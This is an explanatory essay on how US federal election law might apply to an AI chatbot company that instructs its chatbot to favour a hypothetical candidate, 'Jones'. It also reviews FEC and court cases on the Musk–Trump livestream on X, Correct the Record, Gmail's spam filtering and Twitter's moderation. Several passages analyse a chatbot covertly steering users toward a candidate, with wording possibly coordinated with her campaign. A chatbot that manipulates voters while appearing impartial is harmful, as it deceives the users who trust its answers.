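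Elon Musk's companies fail it too. His AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took over the social platform X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, so X and xAI belong to a corporation. Treating SpaceX's shareholders as the owners would not help, because they include investment funds and Alphabet. SpaceX also earns substantial revenue from launching rockets, which is not an internet activity under any reading. Its satellite service, Starlink, is a less clear case, but the regulation classes internet providers as equipment and services and reserves "Internet activities" for things like blogging and hosting a website.

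A chatbot company that its founders owned outright might qualify for the exemption. The text sets no size limit, so it could cover a company with 50 million users and billions in subscription revenue. The FEC's 2006 explanation suggests a narrower purpose. In it, the FEC described a corporation that exists to let an individual take part in internet activity, and said it did not want to exempt companies that operate online merely as a platform for other business. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant looks more like the second kind, even though its revenue comes from the internet.

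Such a company would also have to show that the political work was "uncompensated". The FEC allowed bloggers to sell advertising on their sites without losing the exemption, but it denied the exemption to campaign employees for work the campaign pays them to do. It did not address a salaried engineer who changes a chatbot's instructions at an employer's request. A founder who owned the company alone and wrote the instruction personally would have a better claim, and could then coordinate the wording with the candidate without making a contribution.

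The executives of a company with outside investors probably could not pass off the chatbot's help as their own volunteering, even though the exemption applies regardless of who owns the equipment. The FEC warned in 2006 that a corporation makes an unlawful in-kind contribution if it provides software and internet access for the specific purpose of enabling its employees to influence an election. The executives can endorse a candidate from their personal accounts, but the exemption does not clearly let them use the whole company's resources to help one.

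### Whether a chatbot is a press outlet

Congress exempted news stories, commentary and editorials from the definition of expenditure in 1974, so that newspapers could endorse candidates without filing reports. The FEC's regulation now extends this exemption to websites and "any Internet or electronic publication". The FEC has traditionally asked first whether the speaker is a press entity. If so, it asks whether a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet, and whether the outlet is acting in its "legitimate press function".

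The protection is very broad for outlets that qualify. Under earlier decisions that the FEC collected in 2006, it extends to biased coverage, explicit endorsements and appeals for donations to a candidate. Several commissioners had written that an outlet keeps the protection even if it coordinates with a campaign. If the example company's answers were press commentary, the company could ask Jones's staff what the chatbot should say without making a contribution.

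The argument for including chatbots starts with the fact that the FEC has repeatedly extended the exemption to new media. By 2005, it had accepted cable programs, webcasts of party conventions, and poll results that MTV sent by text message. That year it also accepted Fired Up, a network of partisan websites founded and controlled by a former federal officeholder and a former state party director. Much of Fired Up's content summarized other outlets' articles, with quotations, links and commentary. A chatbot that searches the news and summarizes it for a user does something similar. The company could argue that its instructions to the chatbot are editorial choices, and that the FEC should not judge whether they are fair.

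But the FEC declined to exempt every blog, because some bloggers are not in the regular business of giving news to the public. Most of what a general-purpose chatbot produces is computer code, homework help and the like. The chatbot writes each answer for one person, so rival candidates and journalists have no published edition to read and rebut. Unlike newspaper readers, who can recognize an editorial, the example company's users would not know that an executive had chosen a side.

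In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court denied the exemption to a "special edition" that an anti-abortion group published before an election. People who did not work on the group's regular newsletter had produced the edition, and the group had sent it far beyond its usual readers. The example company could argue that it is using its ordinary product to reach its ordinary users, but its opponents could point to the special instruction it added for one race.

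The argument against seems stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, mainly because news is a small part of what it does. A separate service that published daily AI-written news summaries under the company's name would have a much better claim. The FEC does not appear to have ruled on either.

### The example company, step by step

In the first case, neither the individual exemption nor the press exemption applies, and the company has no contact with the campaign. The table compares three things the company might do.

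| Step | Chatbot praises Jones but never suggests voting for her | Chatbot says "Vote for Jones" | Company buys advertisements on a news site saying "Vote for Jones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public communication? | No | No | Yes |
| Disclaimer? | No | No | Yes |
| Express advocacy? | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Countable expenditure? | No | Probably | Yes |
| More than $250? | Irrelevant | Depends on which costs count | Almost certainly |

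For speakers other than political committees, the FEC requires disclaimers only on public communications with certain content and on electioneering communications, which are limited to broadcast, cable and satellite. The chatbot's answers are neither, so the company can have it tell a million people "Vote for Jones" without disclosing who is behind the message. A political committee must put a disclaimer on its own website even though it pays no placement fee, but the example company is not a committee because electing candidates is not its major purpose.

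The reporting duty depends on express advocacy. If the chatbot only tells users that Jones has a better record on jobs, the company has made no independent expenditure and has nothing to report, however much it spends. If the chatbot says "Vote for Jones", the definition of an independent expenditure can apply, because it does not require a public communication or a placement fee. The company might then have to file a report with the FEC even if it discloses nothing to its users.

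Express advocacy is harder to identify in a conversation than in an advertisement. Suppose a user asks, "Who should I vote for?" and the chatbot replies, "Jones, given what you care about." The reply contains no instruction to vote, but a reasonable person would probably read it as express advocacy because, together with the question, it can hardly mean anything else. If the chatbot only reports that Jones agrees with the user on four issues out of five, the company has a good argument that it merely compared positions.

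The company may not know which of these its chatbot said. An instruction to favor Jones could produce 10,000 answers that urge a vote for Jones and 90,000 that do not, and only the first 10,000 would count. An advertiser can check one script before it airs, but the company would have to search its conversation logs and classify them, and the FEC has given no guidance on how to do so.

Purpose also matters. If the chatbot recommended Jones because of an accident in its training, the company would have spent nothing for the purpose of influencing the election. The chatbot's answers could look the same from outside as those the engineer's instruction produced, and the difference would be in the company's internal records.

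Buying outside advertising removes most of this uncertainty. In 2006, the Chicago Tribune's website charged $5,000 a week for an advertisement at the top of a page, 20 times the $250 that triggers a quarterly report. An advertisement at that price that said "Vote for Jones" would require a disclaimer and a report. One that said only "Ask our chatbot about the Senate race" would require neither, because it contains no express advocacy. If the chatbot then urged everyone who clicked to vote for Jones, the FEC might count the advertisement as a cost of delivering that message, but its rules leave this unclear.

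### Valuing computing and staff time

If the chatbot does urge people to vote for Jones, the company has to work out whether it has spent more than $250. On the previous section's estimates, spending that much could take 25,000 conversations or as few as 68, depending on which costs count. The FEC has no rule for valuing a chatbot's political answers, but some of its other rules offer comparisons.

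One rule covers employees who use their employer's equipment for their own political activity. They must reimburse the employer for occasional use only if it increases overhead or operating costs, and only by the amount of the increase, which resembles counting only the extra computing. They owe the normal rental charge for heavier use, which is closer to a market price. The FEC also uses the normal charge when a website gives a campaign free advertising space, and treats the discount as an in-kind contribution. Both market-price rules cover help given to someone else, but the example company is spending on its own message, so the extra cost seems the more natural measure.

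The FEC has been skeptical of dividing up fixed costs. In 2006, it considered whether state parties should assign part of their websites' costs to federal candidates. A commenter pointed out that pages change daily, so any percentage would be a somewhat arbitrary snapshot, and that a party could lower it by adding pages. The FEC cited these difficulties when it decided against the idea. A chatbot company could lower the political share of its development costs just as easily, because every conversation about a nonpolitical topic, such as cooking, would reduce that share.

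Staff time could matter more than computing, since a few days of an engineer's salary would exceed $250. Salary paid for writing a "Vote for Jones" instruction looks like a payment to influence an election, so the safer reading is that it counts. Citizens United's lawyers opposed regulating internal staff costs when an organization posts its content for free, but their argument concerned the definition of a public communication, a separate question. It is unclear how much of the salary would count if the instruction told the chatbot to favor Jones generally and only some of its answers urged a vote for Jones.

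A cautious company would file a report, which might show $2,000 in wages and $300 in computing, with no indication that the chatbot had discussed the race with 30,000 voters. A company that concluded it was under the threshold would face little risk of enforcement, because the FEC considers the amount of money involved when it decides which violations to pursue.

### The FEC's decision on deceptive AI

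In September 2024, the FEC declined to write a new rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. The advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for one in 2023, concerned mainly about fabricated audio and video of candidates. The commissioners instead explained in an interpretive rule that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses.

That ban would not apply to the example company. It prohibits candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent or another party in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. The company's chatbot does neither, though it misleads users about whether its answers are impartial.

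The FEC still has no chatbot rule, and the eCFR edition of July 16, 2026, shows no amendment to its regulations after February 2025. Commissioner Allen Dickerson, who signed the 2022 proposal on paid promotion as chairman, resigned on April 30, 2025 (Dickerson 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Allen J. Dickerson Upon the Conclusion of His Term*). The commission has lacked a quorum since May 2025. Even if the Senate confirms both pending nominees, the commission would have only four members, and all four would have to vote for a new rule.

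## The Musk–Trump livestream on X

So far, the example company has had no contact with Jones. If it worked with her campaign, its help could count as an in-kind contribution, which corporations may not give in any amount. The FEC considered how that ban applies to a platform's own product in MUR 8301, a case about a conversation on X between Elon Musk and Donald Trump. (MUR stands for "matter under review", the FEC's term for an enforcement case.)

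Musk and Trump spoke for more than two hours on August 12, 2024, when Musk owned most of X and Trump was running for president. They used Spaces, which lets X's users host live audio that anyone on the internet can hear. The event started late, which Musk blamed on a cyberattack. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, completed in March 2025, notes that an anonymous source at X told the Verge there was no attack. Press reports put the audience at about a million.

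Musk told Trump that he had been "excited to endorse" him and that a Trump victory was essential "for the good of the country".

### The complaint and the campaign's two defenses

End Citizens United, a group that campaigns for stricter campaign-finance rules, filed a complaint the next day. In *Complaint*, its president, Muller (2024), argued that X had paid for a virtual campaign event. X employees had run the event and fixed its technical problems, and Musk had given his own time. Muller cited a 1994 advisory opinion, under which an activity that a candidate takes part in results in a contribution if it includes express advocacy. In a press release, End Citizens United (2024) warned of a precedent for "unfettered, direct corporate engagement in campaigns". The complaint did not estimate the event's cost.

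Muller expected X to claim the press exemption and argued against it. Even a press outlet loses the exemption when it departs from its normal work to help a candidate. In 1994, for example, the FEC found reason to believe that a cable company had broken the law by putting flyers against a candidate in its customers' bills. Muller argued that X normally hosts and moderates other people's posts, so a campaign event with its owner was a departure. She added that X should not be able to call itself a publisher when convenient, because it relies on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post.

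Trump's campaign committee, by then renamed Never Surrender, Inc., answered three weeks after he won the election. Its *Response of Never Surrender, Inc* (2024) relied first on the internet exemption. X had carried the conversation on its own website, and nobody had paid it to do so. The committee argued that whatever X had spent was also exempt, as "core input costs" of an exempt message. It also quoted the exemption for companies wholly owned by individuals, although X belonged to another corporation, X Holdings.

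The committee's other defense was the press exemption. Three commissioners had concluded in 2021 that X, then called Twitter, was a press entity, and the committee argued that hosting live events was part of X's ordinary business. Anyone can start a livestream on X, whatever their politics. The podcaster Joe Rogan had also posted an interview with Trump there, which drew more than 25 million views.

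That is a good answer to the claim that the format was unusual. It is less convincing about the staff, because the committee did not show that X assigns engineers to an ordinary user's livestream. Rogan had recorded his interview for his own podcast and used X only to post it.

### The three-part test

A message coordinated with a campaign counts as an in-kind contribution if it is a *coordinated communication*. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025) sets out a three-part test for this, and a message must meet all three parts.

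| Part | Question | The FEC's answer for the livestream |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Did someone other than the campaign pay for the message? | Assumed yes, because X used corporate resources |
| Content | Is it an electioneering communication, or one of four kinds of public communication? | No |
| Conduct | Did the campaign and the payer work together in one of the ways the rules list? | Assumed yes, because Trump took part |

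The four kinds of public communication are messages that republish a campaign's own material, messages that contain express advocacy, messages that amount to express advocacy in other words, and certain messages that mention candidates or parties. The conduct part covers cases where a campaign requests or suggests a message, has substantial discussions about it, or is materially involved in decisions about it. It can also cover cases where the payer and the campaign share a vendor or a former employee. Trump was materially involved because he was one of the two speakers.

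The commissioners dismissed the complaint on content alone. The livestream was not an electioneering communication, because X had carried it over the internet instead of by broadcast, cable or satellite. Nor was it a public communication, because X had used its own platform and not "another person's website". It was therefore not a coordinated communication, and the commissioners concluded that X had made no contribution.

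On this reasoning, the legal outcome depends heavily on the medium, and not on how many people listened, how strongly Musk endorsed Trump or how much X spent. If X had bought two hours on a radio network and aired the same conversation, it would have paid for a public communication containing express advocacy, and Trump's part in it would have made the payment an illegal corporate contribution.

The commissioners did not decide whether the press exemption applied, since they had already found that there was no contribution to exempt. They also did not discuss the 1994 advisory opinion.

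The FEC voted 4–0 to dismiss the case on April 29, 2025, the day before Commissioner Dickerson resigned (Sinram, 2025, *Certification*). The majority included both Democratic commissioners, Broussard and Lindenbaum. FEC cases about large platforms and famous candidates can easily end in a partisan deadlock, so the unanimous vote suggests that all four commissioners thought the rule's text was clear.

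### An outdated definition

The commissioners quoted an old definition of "public communication", which predated the 2022 and 2024 amendments and mentioned only websites. The FEC's own lawyers had also used the old definition, including the spelling "Web site", although the Trump committee had quoted the current one in its response.

The mistake probably did not affect the point the commissioners decided. X did not pay anyone to carry the conversation, and it owns its platform, whether that is called a website or an app. The FEC also explained in 2024 that the amended definition does not apply when a speaker's only costs are for creating a message, or for placing or promoting it on a forum the speaker controls.

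However, the current wording raises a question about the Trump campaign's advertising. According to the FEC, the campaign apparently ran ads on X beforehand to promote the event. For the campaign, X is another person's platform, and the 2024 amendment covers messages that someone pays a platform to promote, so one could argue that the ads made the livestream itself a public communication. Musk's endorsement would then have satisfied the content part of the test, and X would have needed the press exemption or some other defense.

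A reasonable reply is that an advertisement announcing an event is arguably a separate message from the event, and promoting the advertisement is different from paying X to boost the livestream itself. In the FEC's example of paid promotion, a committee posts a video for free and then pays the platform to show it to more people, which is closer to boosting the livestream. The file does not describe the advertisements in enough detail to settle the point, and neither the lawyers nor the commissioners addressed it.

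### What the commissioners left out

The lawyers and the commissioners reached the same result, but their documents differ on two parts of the test. The lawyers wrote that X appeared to have satisfied the payment part by spending corporate resources, and that Trump's involvement appeared to satisfy the conduct part. The commissioners only assumed both for the sake of argument. The FEC has therefore never formally found that X's use of its own staff and servers was a payment.

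The lawyers had also explained that in-kind contributions include "coordinated expenditures", a broader category than coordinated communications. It covers anything a person spends in cooperation with a candidate to influence an election, whether or not the spending produces a message. That explanation is missing from the version the commissioners adopted. They had approved it subject to edits that Vice Chairman Trainor's office circulated on the day of the vote, and those edits probably account for the differences.

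Both documents mention another way the same ban could apply, but neither pursues it. Under a separate rule, a company makes an in-kind contribution if it gives a campaign goods or services for less than the "usual and normal charge". The rule's examples include facilities, equipment, personnel and advertising services. For services, the usual charge is the commercially reasonable hourly or piecework rate at the time.

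Anyone may use Spaces for free, so under the rule X's usual charge for hosting a conversation is arguably zero. But that free service does not include engineers who stand by to keep one particular conversation running. If five engineers had each spent four hours on the event, their time would have been worth $3,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, and even that would have been enough for a violation.

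X could have argued in its defense that any company has its own reasons to fix a product that fails in front of a very large audience. It might have sent the same engineers to rescue any event of that size, but finding out would have required an investigation into who worked on the livestream and on whose instructions.

Several commissioners also define contributions narrowly. In *Statement of Reasons*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor argued in September 2024 that "anything of value" means only goods and services with a market price. Their case concerned a letter from 51 people, mostly former intelligence officials, that had helped Joe Biden in 2020. They said the letter was not a thing of value, partly because its organizer did not normally sell such letters. By that standard, Musk's endorsement was not a thing of value either, however much it helped Trump. An engineer's time has a market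 price, so it could still count as a contribution.

### Correct the Record and the cost of free messages

The FEC had already faced the question of production costs in a larger case involving Correct the Record, a political committee that supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016 and openly coordinated with her campaign. At the time, a committee could give a candidate at most $2,700 per election. The Campaign Legal Center alleged that Correct the Record had spent nearly $6 million in coordination with Clinton's campaign without reporting any of it as a contribution.

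Little of that money paid for advertising. Correct the Record staffed a 30-person "war room" during Clinton's testimony to Congress about the 2012 attack in Benghazi, hired people to answer her critics online, and booked her supporters on television and radio. It also commissioned a poll during a primary debate, which the polling firm posted on its website. The committee argued that all this was exempt because its work ended up as free material on the internet.

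The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that the committee had broken the law. In 2019, the four commissioners then in office split two to two, so the FEC dismissed the complaint. The two who voted against proceeding argued that if an internet message is exempt, so is everything spent to produce it, including staff time, travel, consultants and general overhead. They declined to make the committee separate its internet costs from its other costs because they thought this could discourage political speech online.

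The Campaign Legal Center sued. When judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked the FEC's lawyer where the exemption would end, the lawyer replied, "we are not big on limits". The court ruled for the Center in July 2024, five weeks before the livestream. Writing for the court in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission*, Pillard (2024) held that the exemption does not cover spending "only tangentially related" to an eventual internet message. Money that a group spends on a poll for a candidate is ordinarily a contribution, and posting the results on a blog does not change that. Under the two commissioners' approach, a committee could avoid reporting an employee's whole salary by having the employee blog for part of the day.

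The court left the exemption in place. The Campaign Legal Center did not challenge the rule that an unpaid post is not a contribution, and it accepted that some production costs, such as those of making a video to post online, are also exempt. The judges told the FEC to decide which costs the exemption covers.

Pillard also noted that a coordinated gift generally counts at its usual value even if it came from "a media owner who did not have to shell out money to provide it." Congress and the FEC can therefore regulate free help from a media owner, and they do so for television and newspapers. The FEC's exemption removes the message itself from that rule when it appears online.

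In October 2024, the FEC dismissed the complaint a second time. *Statement of Reasons* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the five-year limit for penalties had passed and that both committees had closed. The FEC had let them close in 2022, while the lawsuit was pending, because of what the commissioners called an administrative oversight. The commissioners instructed their staff to draft a new rule on which production costs are exempt, so that it would apply to everyone and the public could comment. The definition in the eCFR's *Public communication* had not changed by August 2026.

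The FEC released a separate statement by Sean Cooksey, its chairman at the time, together with the one by Broussard and colleagues. Cooksey argued that any cost is exempt if it goes directly into producing or distributing an exempt message. Web hosting, software, designers, actors and staff time can qualify, but opposition research and the debate poll do not, because they are too remote from the eventual post. An organization should divide shared costs, such as rent, according to how it uses them.

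Others disagree about how much should be exempt. In The Hill's *Court rebukes FEC for failing to investigate ‘extreme example’ of coordination*, former commissioner Lee Goodman hoped the FEC would exempt production costs, staff time and software. Tara Malloy, who had argued the case for the Campaign Legal Center, wanted an investigation that would reveal what the two committees had coordinated and what it was worth.

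The commissioners dismissed the livestream complaint without mentioning the court's decision, although the Trump committee had discussed it. The omission may not have changed the outcome. X's servers and the engineers who repaired the stream were much more closely connected to the message than Correct the Record's poll was, so Cooksey's approach would probably exempt their costs. But the FEC has not adopted that approach, and without it, the costs of making a message are not necessarily exempt just because the message is.

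### Engineers and computing for a coordinated chatbot

Suppose the example company asks Jones's campaign what its chatbot should say about her, and two engineers turn the answer into an instruction. Cooksey's approach would probably sort the company's costs like this:

| Cost | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Computing for the chatbot's answers about Jones | Yes |
| Engineers' time writing and testing the instruction | Yes |
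| Office space and servers that the company also uses for other work | Only the share that it uses for those answers |
| A poll on which arguments work best, shared with the campaign | No |
| A summary for the campaign of what voters ask the chatbot | No |
| Engineers' time building software for the campaign | No |

If the two engineers work for three days each at $150 an hour, their time costs $7,200. Computing for 200,000 conversations, at one cent each, adds $2,000. Under Cooksey's approach, the company has contributed nothing to Jones. If the FEC instead decided that production costs are not exempt, the company would have made an illegal contribution of at least $9,200.

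The amount could be much larger if the FEC used the usual charge instead of the company's cost. Chen and colleagues paid five cents per conversation for computing, a rate that would value the computing alone at $10,000. Their full cost, including recruitment through Meta, was $3.68 per conversation, which would value the conversations at $736,000. But the company could argue that there is no usual charge because it does not sell political recommendations. That argument would be much weaker if it sold advertising in its chatbot's answers.

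There are also reasons to doubt that the FEC would exempt a corporation's engineers. The appeals court cited the FEC's 2006 warning about employers that supply software and internet access for their employees' political work. Cooksey relied on the FEC's 2024 explanation that staffing, technology and design costs do not turn a free post into a public communication. But that explanation concerned the post's status, and the court had just held that some spending behind an exempt post can still be a contribution.

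An error would be more serious for the company than it was for Correct the Record. The company may not give a candidate anything, while a political committee may give a limited amount, so part of Correct the Record's help could have been lawful if reported.

### What the example company could do with Jones

Under the reasoning in the livestream case, the company could host a live conversation between its chief executive and Jones in its own app, and the executive could tell listeners to vote for her. Musk used the same format in January 2025 with Alice Weidel, a German politician. The FEC has also approved something similar in advance. The law firm newsletter *FEC OKs Members of Congress Appearing in Online Commercial Content* reports that the FEC found that videos and other material from the company Pray.com would not be in-kind contributions even if members of Congress appeared in them,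 mainly because online content is a public communication only if someone pays to place it elsewhere.

The same reasoning would apply to the chatbot's answers. Jones's staff could suggest the wording, choose which policies to emphasize, and ask the company to focus on users in her state during the final week. The chatbot could then say "Vote for Jones" to a million people. Since the answers would appear only in the company's own product, they would fail the content part of the test and still need no disclaimer.

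This arrangement would be much less visible than the livestream, because the chatbot's users would not know that Jones's staff had helped to write the answers. Musk's listeners knew whom he supported, and Harris's campaign could listen and respond. The FEC's reasoning depends on who owns the platform, so the difference in visibility would not affect the result.

The company would lose that protection if it published the same words elsewhere. An advertisement on a news site, a television spot or a mass mailing with text that Jones's staff had approved would be a coordinated communication and an illegal contribution. If Jones's campaign paid the company to promote the endorsement, the promotion would need a disclaimer, and the company would have to charge its normal rate. The company also could not give her staff free subscriptions, because those are a service with a known price. A careful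 company would not let its engineers work on anything the campaign could use itself.

It is less clear whether the company would have to report its spending to the FEC. An endorsement that a candidate's staff helped to write is not independent in the ordinary sense, which suggests that the rules on independent expenditures would not apply. But if the three-part test decides what counts as coordination, the chatbot's endorsements would not be coordinated and might still be independent expenditures, which the company must report above $250. The commissioners did not have to address this because the livestream complaint alleged only an illegal contribution. Even if the company had to report its spending, they might not pursue the case. Cooksey noted that in 2022 the FEC dismissed a complaint that the software company Expensify had failed to report independent expenditures on emails, partly because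 the emails had cost so little to prepare and send.

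## Gmail's spam filter, Twitter's moderation and the commercial-purpose test

The commissioners dismissed the livestream complaint because of where the conversation appeared, so they never had to decide why X had hosted it. Motive has mattered much more in the FEC's other cases about technology companies. A company can help a candidate without publishing any message of its own, for example by giving the campaign free software or filtering out an opponent's emails. The FEC treats such help as a contribution only if the company gave it to influence an election. Under this *commercial-purpose test*, the FEC finds no contribution if the company acted for business reasons, even if a candidate benefited.

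### The usual and normal charge

A free or discounted service can be an in-kind contribution, as the work of X's engineers might have been. The contribution equals the "usual and normal charge" minus what the campaign paid.

Suppose the example company sells business subscriptions to its chatbot for $20 per person a month. Jones's campaign takes 50 subscriptions for three months, which would normally cost $3,000, but the company charges $1,000. It has contributed the $2,000 difference. But if every customer who buys 50 subscriptions gets half off, the usual charge is $1,500 and the contribution is $500. As the FEC's lawyers noted in a later case, the commission told the event website Meetup in 2004 that a company may serve campaigns on the terms it offers similar customers without making a contribution.

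This calculation requires a price, and many of the things a platform does for a candidate have none. In 2020, Twitter gave blue check marks to candidates whose identity it had confirmed, and it did not sell them to anyone. Two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, argued in 2021 that a check mark was therefore not a "thing of value". They accepted that followers and views have prices, but said a badge did not guarantee a candidate any particular number of either. By their reasoning, the same kind of badge could become a thing of value once Twitter decided to sell it, which it did in 2022 for $8 a month.

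Email services do not charge campaigns for delivery, so a place in a voter's inbox has no price either. The FEC's rule does not value that place at advertising rates, although a law could.

### The North Carolina State study

In March 2022, computer scientists at North Carolina State University published a study of how Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook and Yahoo Mail had filtered campaign emails during the 2020 election. The researchers created 102 accounts, 34 for each service, and signed them up for emails from Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. They recorded which ones went to spam from July 1 to November 30, 2020. The FEC later described the study in detail.

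They left 22 accounts on each service alone, without opening or moving any email. They used the other 12 to test how a user's behavior affected the filter. In four accounts they opened everything, in four they moved every inbox email to spam, and in four they moved every spam email to the inbox. Opening emails made no significant difference, but moving them changed Gmail's results considerably:

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Republican emails marked as spam | Democratic emails marked as spam |
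|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved every inbox email to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved every spam email to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

The other two services, Outlook and Yahoo, did the opposite and filtered more Democratic than Republican emails. Outlook marked 95.8 percent of Democratic emails as spam and 75.4 percent of Republican ones.

The researchers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the companies had created these differences deliberately to influence voters. They could not control how many emails each campaign sent, how long it had been active, or how many other people had marked its emails as spam. Ideally, they would have compared identical emails from a Republican and a Democratic sender, but they considered this impractical.

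### The Republican complaint and Google's answer

In April 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's Senate and House campaign committees filed a complaint with the FEC based on the study. They argued that Gmail had cut off a major source of Republican fundraising, and that this amounted to illegal in-kind contributions from Google to Biden and other Democrats. The only explanations they saw were that Google's filter was much worse than its competitors' or that Google was "putting its thumb on the scale".

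Muhammad Shahzad, a lead author on the study, objected to this use of it. He told the Washington Post that Gmail "isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed" and that people should consider all of the study's findings instead of picking a few. The complaint emphasized results from accounts the researchers had left alone. In accounts where they had moved every spam email to the inbox, the gap between the parties fell from 59 percentage points to about five.

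Google (2022) told the FEC that it filters Gmail for business reasons. About half of all email is spam, some of it dangerous, and Gmail's 1.5 billion users would leave if spam filled their inboxes. The company makes money from advertising and from selling Gmail to businesses as part of a larger package. It said that its filter applied the same rules to every bulk sender, including Google's own YouTube.

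Google also explained how a gap between the parties could arise unintentionally. Its filter uses technical details about the sender and data on which emails users mark as spam or move out of the spam folder. If a campaign sets up its email domain incorrectly, nearly everything it sends may go to spam. Campaigns also differ in how often they send emails and whether they buy their mailing lists. The researchers had not examined these factors, and Google argued that 34 accounts were too few to represent its users.

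The Biden campaign answered that nobody had accused it of doing anything. It listed 18 earlier complaints against Google, Facebook and Twitter in which it said the FEC had already resolved the same legal theory.

### What the FEC decided about Gmail

In January 2023, the FEC found "no reason to believe" that Google had made a contribution. The commission cannot open an investigation without finding reason to believe that someone broke the law, so this ended the case. The FEC found that the filter was in place for "commercial, rather than electoral, purposes". It reasoned that even if the study was sound and Gmail had treated the parties differently, a benefit to one side does not determine whether a company made a contribution. The study showed a correlation between party and spam rates but gave no evidence of Google's purpose.

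The FEC accepted that Google had a credible reason for running a spam filter, without requiring a reason for this filter's results. The commissioners did not find that the filter was unbiased. They acknowledged that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the gap appeared, and without an investigation they could not demand its internal records. Google's general account is plausible, especially since moving emails changed the results so much, but it does not show why Republican emails fared worse in accounts that nobody had touched.

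### RNC v. Google

The RNC also sued Google in October 2022, under laws unrelated to campaign finance. It alleged that Gmail stopped diverting RNC emails to spam once the suit was filed, even though the RNC sent more emails before that November's election. The RNC also said that it had targeted people who engaged with its emails more often and more recently, and that Google's data showed its spam rate was within the recommended limits.

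The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, rejected the suit on January 16, 2026. The law professor Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, summarizes its short opinion:

- The RNC argued that Gmail was a common carrier, like a railroad that must accept every passenger. The judges called this an "imperfect fit" for someone who sends email to Gmail's users, and found no authority for extending California's common-carrier rules to email.
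- The RNC could not sue under California's civil rights law, because it was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one.
- It had not shown that Google owed it a duty of care or had caused it a financial loss. The judges added that such a duty could discourage useful spam filtering.
- It could not get a court order under California's unfair competition law, because by its own account the problem had stopped in October 2022.

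The RNC's most suggestive evidence is that the diversions ended suddenly after it sued. If the lawsuit prompted the change, the filter may not have been learning only from its users. But the judges did not need to decide why the change happened. Goldman thinks Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. The court had no campaign-finance claim before it, so its ruling neither supports nor undermines the FEC's commercial-purpose test.

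### Twitter and the New York Post

On October 14, 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story and stopped users who had shared it from posting until they deleted the link. The FEC received three complaints, one of them from the RNC, alleging that Twitter's restrictions were a contribution to Biden.

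Twitter cited two March 2019 policies that prohibited users from sharing hacked material and private information. In a sworn statement, the head of its Site Integrity Team said that federal law enforcement had warned of foreign "hack-and-leak operations", and that he had heard rumors that one would involve Hunter Biden. Users could still discuss the story if they did not link to it. The FEC considered this explanation credible and in August 2021 unanimously found no reason to believe that Twitter had broken the law.

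The Heritage Foundation's *Election Panel's Giving Twitter a Pass on Hunter Biden Laptop Cover-up* objected that Twitter had let people promote stories about Trump's leaked tax documents. Twitter answered that the New York Times had described Trump's tax returns without republishing them, while the New York Post had printed the emails themselves. The Washington Examiner's later report, *FEC says Twitter acted legally in blocking Hunter Biden laptop stories*, noted that no evidence of foreign hacking had emerged. The test concerns what Twitter was trying to do, so Twitter could have had a commercial purpose even if its decision now looks mistaken.

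One complaint also covered the labels that Twitter put on Trump's posts about election fraud. The FEC dismissed this part because it found no evidence that Twitter coordinated the labels with Biden's campaign. A company's criticism of a candidate is not a contribution to the opponent if the company doesn't coordinate with the opponent's campaign, whatever its motive.

### Anna Paulina Luna's check mark

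Luna, now a member of Congress, ran for a U.S. House seat in Florida in 2020. Twitter had promised to verify candidates, and by February she was the only Republican in her primary without a check mark. She or her campaign asked for one in February, March, June and August, and Twitter sent form replies that gave no reason. She complained to the FEC in October that Twitter had made an in-kind contribution to her opponents by verifying only them.

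Twitter then told the FEC that it had disciplined Luna for an abusive post on August 4, 2019, a month before she became a candidate. Under its published policy, accounts with past violations might not qualify. Twitter cited "internal logs" but did not provide them, and it did not say which rule she had broken.

The FEC's lawyers called this lack of transparency "conspicuous" but did not consider it proof of an electoral motive. They found no sign that Twitter had treated Luna differently from other people with similar violations. Twitter had also disciplined her before she became a candidate, so it could not have been responding to her candidacy. According to the FEC's *MUR #7832*, all six commissioners voted to find no reason to believe that Twitter had broken the law, although they split three to three on adopting their lawyers' analysis.

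Luna also sued the FEC for failing to act on her complaint. In her filing, quoted by Fox News, she described Twitter as giving "something of value to certain candidates" and called the company's reasons irrelevant to the suit.

### Free services that the FEC approved in advance

In 2018, Microsoft asked the FEC for an advisory opinion on giving extra account security to campaigns and other customers involved in elections. The FEC allowed it because Microsoft's reputation could suffer severe and lasting damage if hackers broke into those accounts. The help was valuable to candidates, but Microsoft had a reason to offer it that did not depend on who won.

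A company does not have to help both parties. In 2017, the FEC considered an app that would let users contribute to candidates through their card purchases. Its owners planned to feature only Democrats and market the app to Democratic users, because their research suggested that this would attract the most customers. The FEC approved the plan, saying that companies may choose which campaigns to serve if they use "objective business criteria" to protect the commercial viability of their product.

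Google's request in 2022 was more controversial. While the Republican complaint was pending, the company proposed a pilot program in which Gmail's usual spam filter would not apply to emails from candidates, parties and leadership PACs (committees that politicians use to support other candidates). Participants would have to meet security requirements. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022) approved the pilot as a free service offered "on a nonpartisan basis". The commission accepted that Google wanted to protect its brand and collect data to improve Gmail.

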